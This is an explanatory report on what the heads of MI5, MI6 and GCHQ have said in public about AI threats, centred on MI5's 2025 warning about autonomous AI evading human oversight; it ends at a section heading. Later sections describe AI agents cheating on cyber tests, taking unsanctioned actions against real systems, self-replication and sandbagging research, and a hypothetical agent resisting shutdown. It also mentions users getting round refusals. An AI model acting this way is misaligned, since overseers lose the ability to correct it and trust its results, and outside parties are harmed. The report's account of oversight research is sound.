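# British intelligence chiefs' public statements on AI threats

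## The three British services and how their heads came to speak in public

MI5, MI6 and GCHQ are the United Kingdom's three main intelligence services. For most of the twentieth century, governments said as little as possible about them, and their heads did not speak in public. The heads now give speeches, take questions from journalists and occasionally write for newspapers, and for several years they have spoken about artificial intelligence (AI). They first discussed its use by spies, terrorists and propagandists. In October 2025 the head of MI5 added a warning about AI systems that might escape human control. Geo News' *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reports that the head of MI6, speaking in Doha on 5 December 2026, urged countries, businesses and individuals to prepare for a period of cyber disruption.

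### What each service does

MI5, formally the Security Service, works inside the UK. The *Security Service Act 1989* makes it responsible for protecting national security, in particular against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the agents of foreign powers and attempts to overthrow parliamentary democracy. It also helps the police fight serious crime.

MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), works abroad. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives it the task of obtaining information about "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands", along with unspecified "other tasks" relating to those people. It gathers this information mainly through human intelligence, in which its officers recruit agents, people who have access to secrets and agree to pass them on.

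Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) intercepts communications. The 1994 Act also allows it to interfere with equipment that produces signals, so its remit includes hacking. GCHQ also advises the government, the armed forces and the public on protecting information. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does much of this work.

Both Acts place the services under "the Secretary of State", which in British law can mean any of several senior ministers. In practice MI5 answers to the Home Secretary and the other two to the Foreign Secretary. Each head also gives the Prime Minister an annual report, which the public does not see.

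### Who has led them since 2020

| Service | Title of its head | Minister | Heads since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI5 | Director General | Home Secretary | Sir Ken McCallum, from April 2020 |
| MI6 | Chief, or "C" | Foreign Secretary | Sir Richard Moore, from October 2020; Blaise Metreweli, from October 2025 |
| GCHQ | Director | Foreign Secretary | Sir Jeremy Fleming, from 2017; Anne Keast-Butler, from May 2023 |

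All three services kept the same heads throughout 2026. McCallum gave his yearly speech as head of MI5 on 13 October. *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow* (Martin, 2026) quoted Keast-Butler as GCHQ's director on 2 December, and Metreweli spoke in Doha as MI6's chief on 5 December. Intelligence Online's *Ken McCallum, patron "normal" d'un MI5 soucieux de son image* (2026) reported in September that McCallum still had the government's backing and could become MI5's longest-serving head.

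McCallum has led MI5 since 2020, so a new Director General cannot explain any change in what MI5 has said about AI since then. At MI6, however, a change of tone after autumn 2025 might simply reflect the change of chief. Metreweli, the new chief, previously ran the service's technology work, a job traditionally titled "Q", and had studied psychology and AI, as she recalled in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*.

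The heads have also worked in one another's services. Fleming and Keast-Butler were both deputy heads of MI5 before they took over GCHQ, according to PublicTechnology's *GCHQ appoints first female leader*, and Metreweli also spent part of her career at MI5. Similar warnings from two of them are therefore not wholly independent opinions.

### From official silence to televised lectures

Before the head of a secret service can speak in public, the government has to admit that the service exists, a step known as avowal. For MI5 the decisive step was the 1989 Act, which opens with the words "There shall continue to be a Security Service", a tacit admission that the service, which dates from 1909, already existed. The 1994 Act used the same wording for MI6 and GCHQ.

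Accounts differ on when the government publicly acknowledged MI6. Associated Press' *Top British spy delivers 1st public speech* (2010) gives 1992, when Prime Minister John Major acknowledged the service in Parliament. Sir John Sawers, its chief from 2009, gave 1994, the year of the Intelligence Services Act. "We British move slowly on such things," he said, according to the text in Pro Rhetoric's *What value do we get from secrecy*.

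MI5's *Director General* page describes the Director General as the service's only avowed member, meaning the only one whose identity it discloses. MI6 has the same tradition, as Rugman explained in *MI6 chief's 'historic' speech* (2010). GCHQ is less strict and names several senior people at the NCSC. For MI5 and MI6, though, the public record on AI consists very largely of what their successive heads have chosen to say.

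Stella Rimington, who took over MI5 in early 1992, was the first Director General whose appointment the government announced. In July 1993 the service published a booklet about its work and let photographers into her office. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Lifts Curtain on Security Agency* (1993) treated this as a dramatic unveiling. In June 1994 she gave the Richard Dimbleby Lecture, "Security and Democracy: Is There a Conflict?", on BBC television. *Since the Cold War*, Christopher Andrew's history on MI5's website, calls this the first public appearance by a Director General. She disclosed that nearly half of MI5's resources went on Irish terrorism, according to The Independent's *MI5 says 80% of terror plots foiled* (1994).

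A lecture was much more comfortable than giving evidence to a House of Commons committee. Members of one such committee had earlier invited Rimington to do so, but the government prevented it, according to The Independent's *Security chief to appear on TV*. She did appear before a committee of parliamentarians later in 1994, but this was the new Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members the Prime Minister chose.

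The other two services waited until 2010. That October, Iain Lobban gave the first public speech by a director of GCHQ, on cyber warfare. On 28 October, Sawers became the first serving chief of MI6 to give a public speech, as Channel 4 News' *LIVE BLOG* (2010) noted. Addressing the Society of Editors, he argued that debate about MI6 was poorly informed, partly because the service had guarded its secrets so closely. He spent much of the speech defending secrecy, and he also answered allegations that British intelligence had been complicit in torture.

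Speeches have since become routine. Mark Phythian, writing for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, says a 2018 lecture by Sir Alex Younger, Moore's predecessor, broke significant ground. He connects Fleming's speeches as head of GCHQ in the same period with the need to rebuild trust after Edward Snowden, an American contractor, leaked details of mass surveillance in 2013. In December 2025 Metreweli promised to "continue the practice of speaking publicly" and gave public trust as her reason.

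### The forms a public statement takes

The most regular of these public statements is MI5's threat update, in which the Director General tells an invited audience at Thames House, the service's London headquarters, about the threats to the country. MI5 then publishes the text. MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022) is typical in being mostly about terrorism and Russia, China and Iran, which leaves less room for AI. The update is called annual, but the one in October 2024 was the first for two years, as The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?* pointed out. McCallum has since spoken each October.

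The heads of MI6 and GCHQ have no equivalent regular event, but they give occasional lectures with varying hosts and themes. Fleming devoted his October 2022 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, to China and technology. In his farewell speech in Istanbul in September 2025, Moore talked mainly about Russia and advertised a dark web portal through which would-be informants could contact MI6. Three months later Metreweli said she would not give "a global threat tour" and also concentrated on Russia. The absence of AI from such a lecture may only mean that the speaker chose another subject.

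Journalists can often ask questions after a speech, and news reports tend to combine the answers with the speech. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), for instance, summarises McCallum's October 2026 speech and the questions that followed in a single list. A remark that appears in the press but not in the official text may well be genuine, though it will usually be less carefully worded.

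Sometimes the heads appear with their counterparts from allied countries. The closest allies are the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement between the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The heads of the five domestic services have jointly launched security advice for organisations, and in September 2024 Moore and William Burns, then director of the CIA, wrote a joint article for the *Financial Times*. A joint text has to suit more than one government, so it probably reflects what the allies could agree on more than any one head's views.

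Analysts at the NCSC also publish written assessments of particular cyber threats, with definite forecasts of a kind that speeches rarely contain. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports one such judgement from a 2026 lecture by the NCSC's head: by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology, at scale, across critical national infrastructure. Readers will be able to check this forecast in 2028 because it gives a date and British analysts tie the word "likely" to a range of probability.

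Phythian observes that the UK, unlike the United States, publishes no formal annual threat assessment, and that the Intelligence and Security Committee does not take evidence from the agencies in public. This is why he welcomes the service heads' speeches, and why people who want to know how the services see AI read those speeches so closely.

### How a speech is prepared and cleared

Little is public about who drafts or approves a speech. By law, each head must ensure that the service discloses information only where its functions require it, or for a few other purposes such as criminal proceedings. The list of exceptions is longest for MI6, whose chief may also disclose information "in the interests of national security". All three heads must also ensure that their service does nothing to further the interests of a political party.

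These duties restrict some statements about AI more than others. An account of how a particular terrorist used a chatbot would draw on secret material, so it would have to pass the disclosure test. A general warning about where the technology is heading need not contain secrets, and the tighter constraint on it is likely to be political, because parties argue about how to regulate AI.

The best evidence on whether ministers clear these speeches dates from 1994. The Independent reported that Rimington consulted the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, before her lecture that year, and that the Prime Minister was "perfectly happy" for her to go ahead. Downing Street added that the government would not "vet" the text. It is unclear whether this is still the practice. *"Britain's secret frontline" MI6 Chief speaks in public for the first time* reports that Sawers said in 2010 that he sought the Foreign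 Secretary's approval for operations that carried political risk, but he was not talking about speeches.

Recent texts look loosely coordinated. Metreweli's December 2025 speech cited one that the Foreign Secretary had given the week before, and she and Moore both referred approvingly to remarks by McCallum. Officials also have reason to be careful about wording. In September 2025 prosecutors dropped a case against two men charged with passing information to China, reportedly because they could not obtain a government statement that China was a threat to national security, and a political row followed. Since then, officials have probably read drafts closely before a head of service called anything a "threat", including AI.

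### Misuse and loss of control

Most of the recent statements concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One example is the newest model behind a popular chatbot, which can draft a letter, plan a holiday and write a computer program.

The heads describe two kinds of danger from AI. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as when a fraudster clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother to ask for money. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot correct or stop. A small-scale example would be an AI assistant that is asked to tidy an inbox, starts deleting important messages, and carries on after its owner tells it to stop. The owner can still switch off the computer, but the serious worry is about far more capable systems, for which there is no such easy remedy.

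Misuse and loss of control can overlap. A criminal might release an AI program to break into one company's network and then find that it has spread well beyond the target and no longer responds to commands. But the two call for different responses. Against misuse, an intelligence service can do its usual work of finding the people responsible and learning their plans. In a pure case of loss of control, nobody has a plan to discover, and much of the remedy lies with the engineers who build and test the models.

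The services' legal remits reflect the older kind of threat, which comes from people. MI6's function concerns the actions and intentions of "persons", and the dangers that the 1989 Act lists for MI5 are all things that people do. MI5's general duty to protect national security is broad enough to cover an AI system that escapes human control, and MI6 can spy on the people who build one abroad. Still, neither Act was written with such a system in mind, and a head who raises loss of control is extending the job's traditional subject matter.

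The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that is not an intelligence service, does most of the state's testing of advanced AI models. It checks them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

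## MI5 speeches before 2025: stolen research, propaganda and terrorism

Before becoming Director General in 2020, Ken McCallum trained as a mathematician and, from 2018, spent part of his time on new technology and AI, according to the BBC's *New MI5 chief says UK facing 'nasty mix' of threats* (2020). But in his first four years in the post he said little in public about the dangers of AI, and much of what he did say was about foreign states stealing the technology.

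### Hardly a mention, 2020 to 2022

McCallum gave his first public address as head of MI5 on 14 October 2020. He covered terrorism and the growing activity of Russia, China and Iran, including online disinformation and threats to academic research. HSToday's long summary of the speech does not mention AI. McCallum told reporters that day that AI had "massive applicability for our business", but he discussed it only as a help to MI5 in jobs such as translation and searching suspects' devices.

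His next speech, in July 2021, does not mention AI. The text, MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021), does cover several problems that people now associate with AI. McCallum described "troll farms", which use social media to deepen divisions in other countries, foreign spies who were stealing or copying British universities' discoveries, and teenagers drawn into right-wing extremism online. He singled out end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message, for a warning. He said Facebook's plans for it would "hand a gift to the terrorists".

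In July 2022 McCallum spoke in London alongside Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, to warn business and university leaders about the Chinese Communist Party. In the text that MI5 (2022) published, he mentions AI twice, each time as one item in a list and as something valuable that Britain might lose. He told the audience that if they worked on "cutting-edge tech, AI, advanced research or product development", the party probably wanted their know-how. Later he said that a new law on foreign investment was producing a steady flow of cases, some of them about data and AI.

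He did not mention AI by name in his November 2022 threat update. The closest reference in the text on MI5's website is to a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to improve how MI5 analyses data. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and millions of people tried a capable chatbot for the first time.

McCallum had told reporters in 2020 how useful AI could be, so MI5 was not ignoring it. But these speeches suggest that he did not yet count AI among the threats the public most needed to hear about, at a time when terrorists and foreign spies were doing plenty of harm without it.

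### How a flattering message leads to stolen know-how

McCallum's 2022 address described how the theft works. In one of his examples, a British aviation expert received an online message from someone who appeared to represent a company that was hiring. Chinese intelligence officers were running the "company". The expert went through what looked like a normal recruitment process and received an attractive job offer. He travelled to China twice, where his hosts wined and dined him before asking for detailed technical information about military aircraft and paying him for it. MI5 then stepped in.

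A stranger who asks for military secrets in a first message will probably get no reply, but the same request is harder to turn down after a job offer, two trips and some generous dinners. McCallum quoted MI5 advice from 1990 that described how Chinese intelligence officers patiently build up "a debt of obligation" until the target struggles to refuse a favour. He said the tactics had not changed since then, but the internet allowed spies to use them on a far larger scale.

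An AI researcher could go through the same stages. Suppose a consultancy she has never heard of offers her a fee for a short overview of her field, which she can write from published papers. It then asks which methods she thinks work best and, once she has taken the money, how her employer prepares the data for its models. Each request goes only slightly further than the one before.

Spies can obtain knowledge through business deals, without having to deceive an individual. McCallum also described the case of Smith's Harlow, a British precision engineering firm that made an agreement with a Chinese company in 2017. The Chinese company paid £3 million for quality control procedures and training, obtained more of the firm's valuable knowledge, and then abandoned the deal. Smith's Harlow went into administration in 2020. Spies can also use research partnerships and students to obtain knowledge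 from universities. After Britain tightened its vetting of foreign researchers in sensitive subjects, more than 50 students with links to the Chinese military left the country.

McCallum specified that he was talking about the party and parts of the Chinese state, and said that having almost 150,000 Chinese students in Britain was nearly always good for both sides. He said MI5 was running seven times as many investigations into Chinese activity as in 2018.

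However, the thefts he described in 2022 were mainly of aerospace and engineering technology, and none involved AI. He based his warning to AI researchers on what China had taken in other fields and on its published ambitions to lead in advanced technology. That inference was reasonable, but the speech gives no example from which an outsider could judge how much British AI research had already been stolen.

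### The Five Eyes meeting in California

McCallum gave no threat update in 2023. He made his main public statement on AI that year on 17 October at Stanford University, in Silicon Valley, where the heads of the Five Eyes domestic security services appeared together in public for the first time. Wray invited the others, and Condoleezza Rice, the former US Secretary of State, chaired the discussion. The chiefs also held a closed session with entrepreneurs and investors.

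Their main subject was again China's theft of research. In an interview during the event, reported in the BBC's *MI5 head warns of 'epic scale' of Chinese espionage*, McCallum said suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK through sites such as LinkedIn. In the previous year, MI5 had also seen more than 20 cases in which Chinese companies sought, or considered seeking, access to sensitive British technology while hiding China's full role, often behind complicated company structures. MI5 believed another Chinese company had acquired research data stolen from a leading British university.

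The figure of 20,000 does not show that the activity doubled in two years, although the BBC described it as double the one previously reported. McCallum's July 2021 figure of "over 10,000 disguised approaches" covered approaches by foreign spies in general, whereas the later one counts people approached by suspected Chinese agents. Both also look like running totals, which can only go up, and a service that looks harder will find more. McCallum did not say how many of the 20,000 replied, how many disclosed anything, or how many worked on AI.

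China's embassy in Washington called the charges "groundless allegations and smears" and said that China was committed to protecting intellectual property, according to The CyberWire's *a stern glance from all five eyes*.

### Why AI is worth stealing

Wray was more specific than McCallum about AI as a target. He said that America led the world in AI and that the Chinese were therefore "keenly interested in stealing our AI", according to the transcript published by the Hoover Institution (2023), the Stanford research centre that hosted the event. He added that China had already stolen more personal and corporate data than any other country, and that AI would help it to make sense of that data and hack more effectively.

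The chiefs did not explain what a thief would take. One thing a thief could take is a finished model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer has adjusted during training until the model gives useful answers. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of money, but copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison. Someone with a stolen copy and enough computers can run the model where its developer cannot see how they use it. They can also train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

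Spies can also steal knowledge of how to build such models, including how a company chooses its data, which training methods work at large scale, and which expensive experiments failed. This knowledge may be worth more in the long run, because a rival can use it to build its own next model after a stolen one has become outdated. Researchers carry much of it in their heads, so a spy can use a fake job offer to get it from them without breaking into a computer.

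McCallum saw much more at stake than lost profits. He said in MI5's *Five Eyes launch drive to secure innovation* (2023) that the states leading in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology "will have the power to shape all our futures". His argument is about which governments hold the technology, and it assumes AI will do what its owners want. If anything, it gives democracies a reason to develop AI quickly as well as guard it.

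### Protecting companies and universities

The meeting produced five security principles for companies developing new technology. In Britain, the National Protective Security Authority (MI5's protective arm) and the NCSC published fuller guidance for start-ups on investors, suppliers, travel and computer networks. McCallum said at Stanford that it would be "a false victory" if the average start-up became as hard to spy on as MI5.

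Universities pose a harder problem because they depend on openness. McCallum said he supported their work with foreign researchers, but suggested that a university probably did not want the Chinese military to sponsor a PhD student in advanced robotics. He cited a survey in which 84% of the universities that had received MI5's research security guidance said they had changed how they made decisions. That is encouraging, but the survey did not measure whether they lost less research.

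In April 2024 McCallum briefed the heads of leading research universities on how foreign states were targeting sensitive research. AI was one of many fields at risk, and the advice was much the same for all of them: universities should know who is funding a project, who is working on it and where the results might go.

### Terrorists and deepfakes

At the Stanford meeting, McCallum also made his first substantial remarks about people using AI to do harm. On stage he spent only about 80 words on the danger, partly because he did not want "to give good ideas to bad people". He said AI might give both sophisticated and less sophisticated adversaries "new access to dangerous knowledge", perhaps sooner than expected. He then spent roughly twice as long on how AI could help MI5.

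He also told reporters that deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, had the potential to cause "confusion and dissension and chaos", according to Counter Terror Business' *MI5 chief warns of emerging AI threat at Five Eyes Summit*. He worried that the technology had improved so much that groups other than foreign intelligence services might use it to influence public opinion, including in elections. He added that AI might enable terrorism by spreading dangerous knowledge.

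Bomb-making illustrates the concern about knowledge. Instructions already exist online, but a would-be attacker has to find them, work out which are reliable and understand them. A chatbot could do much of that work and answer questions when something went wrong. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users can sometimes get round the refusals by disguising what they want.

Wray said that the FBI had already seen people do this, which was the firmest public evidence of terrorist misuse from the meeting. McCallum spoke about what might happen, and his comments quoted by Counter Terror Business include no British example. The difference may reflect what each service had found, or only how much each man was willing to disclose.

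### Back to the margins in 2024

McCallum spoke at the Counter Terrorism Operations Centre in London on 8 October 2024. MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update* (2024) calls the threat environment he described the most complex the service had ever seen. The number of MI5 investigations into state threats, meaning hostile acts by foreign states short of war, had risen by 48% in a year. McCallum also stressed how much today's threats depend on the internet, where lone terrorists absorb propaganda and Russia finds criminals to do its work.

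techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024), a detailed summary by the technology industry's trade association, mentions AI only once, as a tool that helps MI5 spot threats in large amounts of information. It does not mention terrorists using chatbots or foreign states using deepfakes.

Other British officials were giving misuse more attention. Later that month the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2024), who examines how the country's terrorism laws work in practice, gave a speech on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. He considered whether it might sometimes weaken terrorist propaganda, because people might stop believing genuine footage of atrocities if deepfakes became common enough. The subject was clearly ready for public discussion, so McCallum seems to have kept his remarks brief because he judged other threats more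 pressing.

### The missing danger

All these warnings are about theft or misuse, and McCallum did not raise the risk of losing control of AI. In 2021 he reassured his audience that "none of these threats is capable of destroying life as we know it".

In late 2023, two weeks after the Stanford meeting, the British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, with loss of control on the agenda. McCallum did not discuss the problem until his October 2025 speech (Insurance Journal, 2025). Before then, he may have thought it was best left to the newly founded AISI, or too speculative for a speech about active investigations.

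## MI5's October 2025 warning about AI that escapes human control

McCallum gave his next threat update at Thames House on 16 October 2025. Towards the end, he warned that AI systems might one day cause harm without any spy or terrorist directing them. He said he would choose his words carefully, but journalists, ministers and peers have since repeated the warning in stronger terms.

### Where AI came in the speech

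McCallum's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* runs to about 2,750 words. About 290 of them (11%) cover AI, compared with roughly 180 on Iran. Only about 130 (5%) cover AI systems that escape human control.

McCallum discussed AI last among the threats, after covering terrorism, Russia, Iran and China and giving some advice on protective security. He introduced it as "one last risk I can't ignore". He then turned to the courts' criticism of MI5 for giving false evidence, and closed by thanking his staff.

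Earlier in the speech, he said the number of people MI5 was investigating over state threats had risen by 35% in a year. The 48% rise he announced in 2024 was in investigations, not people, so the two figures do not show whether growth was slowing. He said MI5 had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal plots backed by Iran since his last update, and that it and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020.

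He gave no figures about AI. This may have been because he presented AI that escapes control as a future risk, with nothing yet to count, unlike plots and suspects. The speech's topic labels on MI5's *News and Speeches* page include Northern Ireland, which got only a few lines, but not AI. The website may have had no label for AI.

### What people were already doing with AI

McCallum began with misuse. He said would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and target reconnaissance. In California two years earlier, he had said only that AI might give such people dangerous knowledge. Now he said they were looking for it, but he didn't say whether any of them had found it.

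He was more definite about foreign states, which he said "exploit AI to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyber attacks". But he did not name a country, an election or an attack, or say that any state had changed an election's result.

He then described how MI5 itself used AI. Its teams ran automated searches through images they had collected to find "the one with a gun in it", and through large volumes of suspects' messages to find a phrase that revealed an assassination plot. In both examples, an investigator can review what the software finds and decide whether it matters.

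Up to this point McCallum was talking about AI much as he had before, as a tool that people use for good or ill.

### The sentence about loss of control

He then said that MI5 had spent more than a century outwitting human and "sometimes inhuman" adversaries. It now also needed to "scope out the next frontier", by which he meant "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

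An autonomous system can carry out a long task without a person approving each step. Software companies already sell AI agents that do this, and a business might use one to answer customers' emails or fix software bugs. McCallum was concerned about autonomous systems that also escape human supervision.

He qualified the sentence heavily, describing the risks as "potential" and "future" and saying that the systems "may" evade control. The phrase "scope out" also implies that the size of the problem was still unknown.

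McCallum did not explain how a system might escape. Researchers at the House of Lords Library distinguished two routes in a briefing for a debate on his warning. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising a system properly, perhaps because it works too fast to follow or because they trust it too much. In active loss of control, the system undermines supervision. Someone may have designed it to do so, or its developers may have given it a goal that leads to behaviour they never wanted.

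The word "evade" suggests an AI system that actively avoids human control. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to keep a website running at all times. If the agent has learned to treat every interruption as a failure, it may try to stop an engineer from shutting it down for repairs, even though nobody intended that and the agent has no hostility toward the engineer.

The Library's researchers reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, they would become a significant risk. McCallum's use of the word "may" was consistent with these views.

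### Hollywood scenarios and the word "reckless"

After giving the warning, McCallum acknowledged the risk of "hype and scare-mongering", said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and called himself, on the whole, a "tech optimist".

McCallum's statement that he was not forecasting film scenarios does not rule them out. He did not specify which films he had in mind or how much harm he thought an AI system could do. Someone who fears human extinction and someone who fears an expensive accident at a power company could both quote him in support.

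He said AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but he thought it "reckless" to ignore the damage it could do anyway. An AI system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile, just as a badly programmed medical device can injure a patient.

McCallum used his strongest word in the passage, "reckless", for people who ignore the risk. He did not accuse AI companies of recklessness or call for limits on what they build. We also can't infer much from the word about how likely he thought the harm was, because it can be reckless to ignore even a small chance of a disaster.

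He argued that the risk was real enough to deserve serious study now by organisations including MI5. He did not say when such systems might appear or give a probability, and he did not claim that MI5 had seen a case. "May" is not a term on the British analysts' probability scale either, so nobody will be able to judge the warning right or wrong.

### The work under way

McCallum said people would expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be "thinking deeply, today" about how to defend the country in the years ahead. He ended the passage with "We're on the case."

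He assured listeners that work was happening but gave almost no detail. He did not mention a team, a budget or a division of labour, and the word "thinking" suggests the work was at an early stage. He did not announce a dedicated centre until his next threat update, a year later.

The government gave a little more detail on 5 November 2025, when Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, answered a written question about the speech. He said the Home Office worked with the intelligence services, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute to assess threats and shape policy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This included work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In December the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* described the NCSC and defence science agencies as working closely with AISI.

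AISI had the technical expertise to test the models. MI5 could contribute knowledge of hostile states and of how people conceal what they are doing, but McCallum did not specify what MI5's role would be.

### How the press reported it

Most of the main reports led with something other than the AI warning. The Associated Press headlined its report *MI5 chief says China is a security threat to UK* (2025) while officials were still trading blame over the collapsed China spying case. Reuters led its main story, *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025), with hostile states and terrorism.

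The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* mentioned AI in one sentence near the end. That sentence paired the benefits of AI with the remark about recklessness and omitted autonomous systems. A reader could easily have assumed that McCallum was talking about criminals using chatbots.

Reuters ran a separate story on AI by Michael Holden, who wrote that systems acting without human control "could one day pose a security threat". This is a fair paraphrase, and Insurance Journal's headline, *UK Spy Chief Warns of AI Danger, Though Not Disaster-Movie Doom* (2025), kept the disclaimer. But Holden added the comparison with the "Terminator" films, which McCallum had not named.

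Some smaller changes in Holden's story affected the meaning. He wrote that terrorists "employed" AI, whereas McCallum had said they tried to. He also cut GCHQ and AISI from the quotation about the work under way, so MI5 seemed to be doing the thinking alone.

The Press Association, a British news agency, focused on loss of control. Its report, published in The Independent as *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*, began by saying that British spies had "begun work on tackling" the potential risk from "rogue" AI. McCallum did not use the words "rogue" or "out-of-control", and tackling a risk sounds more advanced than thinking about it. The report did quote nearly all of the relevant passage, including the disclaimer.

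The Western Daily Press cut further, dropping "potential" from the headline of *MI5 looking at risk from out-of-control AI* (2025). In Greece, Protothema wrote in the headline of *Warning from British intelligence on AI* that AI "can escape human oversight and control", presenting a future possibility as a present ability.

### How ministers and peers repeated it

Lord Hanson's written answer was also firmer than the speech. He said McCallum believed that misuse or loss of control of AI "poses serious risks", but McCallum had not called the risk serious and had described loss of control as a future risk. Still, the Home Office could have played down the warning if it thought McCallum had gone too far.

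On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords held a short debate on how to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, had quoted McCallum's warning in full in the question for debate, but he left out "potential future" when he quoted it again in his speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He then moved on to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, and asked the government to recognise it as an extinction threat and prevent its development in Britain. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, had helped him prepare.

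Baroness Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, called superintelligent AI the riskiest type and said McCallum had noted that it would be reckless to ignore it. McCallum had not mentioned superintelligence or extinction. The peers may be right about both, and they cited prominent scientists and company executives who share their concern. But McCallum's speech is not evidence that he agrees with them.

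Lord Leong, replying for the government, kept closer to the original warning. He said it was about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios", and that advanced AI had become relevant to national security. He also mentioned a fund of up to £15 million for alignment research.

Two weeks later another peer, Earl Russell, said in a question recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026) that the head of MI5 had warned about harm from autonomous systems "free of human oversight". In his next sentence he cited a large espionage campaign in which hackers had used AI agents. That campaign was misuse, because people had chosen the targets and wanted the results. A case of agents escaping their operators' control would have been better evidence for McCallum's concern, but Earl Russell had no such case to cite in January 2026.

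### What AISI had measured by the end of 2025

In December 2025, two months after the speech, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests on more than 30 advanced AI systems. AISI's researchers had measured several abilities that a system would probably need to escape control.

| What AISI measured | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the best models on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
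| Length of cyber task, in human working time, that models could complete half the time | Under ten minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Success of the best models on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |

The first two rows show how much work a model can do without help. That ability is useful to an honest customer, but it also means a model could go further wrong before anyone noticed.

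Self-replication is more directly relevant to escape. A program that can copy itself to other computers is harder to switch off, because its operators have to find every copy. AISI tested separate parts of the process, such as obtaining money and computing power. The models did best at the early stages and struggled with the later ones, which required setting up a copy on another machine and keeping it running.

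A score of 60% therefore does not mean that a model could escape six times out of ten. If escape took four steps and a model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The tasks were also simpler than a real escape, and AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

The tests in the table measure what models can do when asked, but McCallum's warning also depends on what they do unasked. To investigate this, AISI's researchers looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test, hiding what it can do. Models could sandbag when told to, but when the researchers used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 records of past tests, they found no case in which a model had reasoned about doing so on its own initiative.

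The researchers were cautious about that result. In a few cases models had noticed they were being tested and acted differently, and the researchers accepted that their monitoring might have missed some sandbagging. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was less cautious, stating that no models in the tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". This wording makes a failure to detect such behaviour sound like proof that it was absent.

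These results support how McCallum described the risk in October 2025. The relevant abilities were improving quickly, which made the risk worth studying, but AISI had no evidence that any model had tried to escape unprompted.

### The incident of August 2026

In 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, faster than its 2025 estimate of every eight months. On 21 July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber ability, meaning that they found ways to score well without doing the tasks as the examiners intended.

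In early August AISI disclosed a more serious case, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. The agents ran on models from the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reported 19 such actions and described the tests as permissive. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, called the actions attacks.

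AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of test runs, the agents used this access against real systems that were not part of their task, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, with help from the NCSC, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

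In a second headline for Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Scientific American said agents had gone "rogue" again. The word fits this incident better than it fitted McCallum's speech, because these agents had gone beyond their instructions. However, AISI had set them to work on hacking, with few restrictions. They acted in ways their operators did not intend, which is the first half of loss of control, but AISI was able to stop the tests.

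The figure of 19 also does not show how often agents behave like this, which would require the total number of runs. More systematic evidence followed on 28 September, when AISI reported on simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other organisations rely on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models had.

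When McCallum spoke in October 2025, he had no public example of AI agents acting against real people without permission. Ten months later there was one, an incident at the institute he had named as MI5's partner in thinking about the problem.

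## MI5's October 2026 threat update and its AI Threat Assessment Centre

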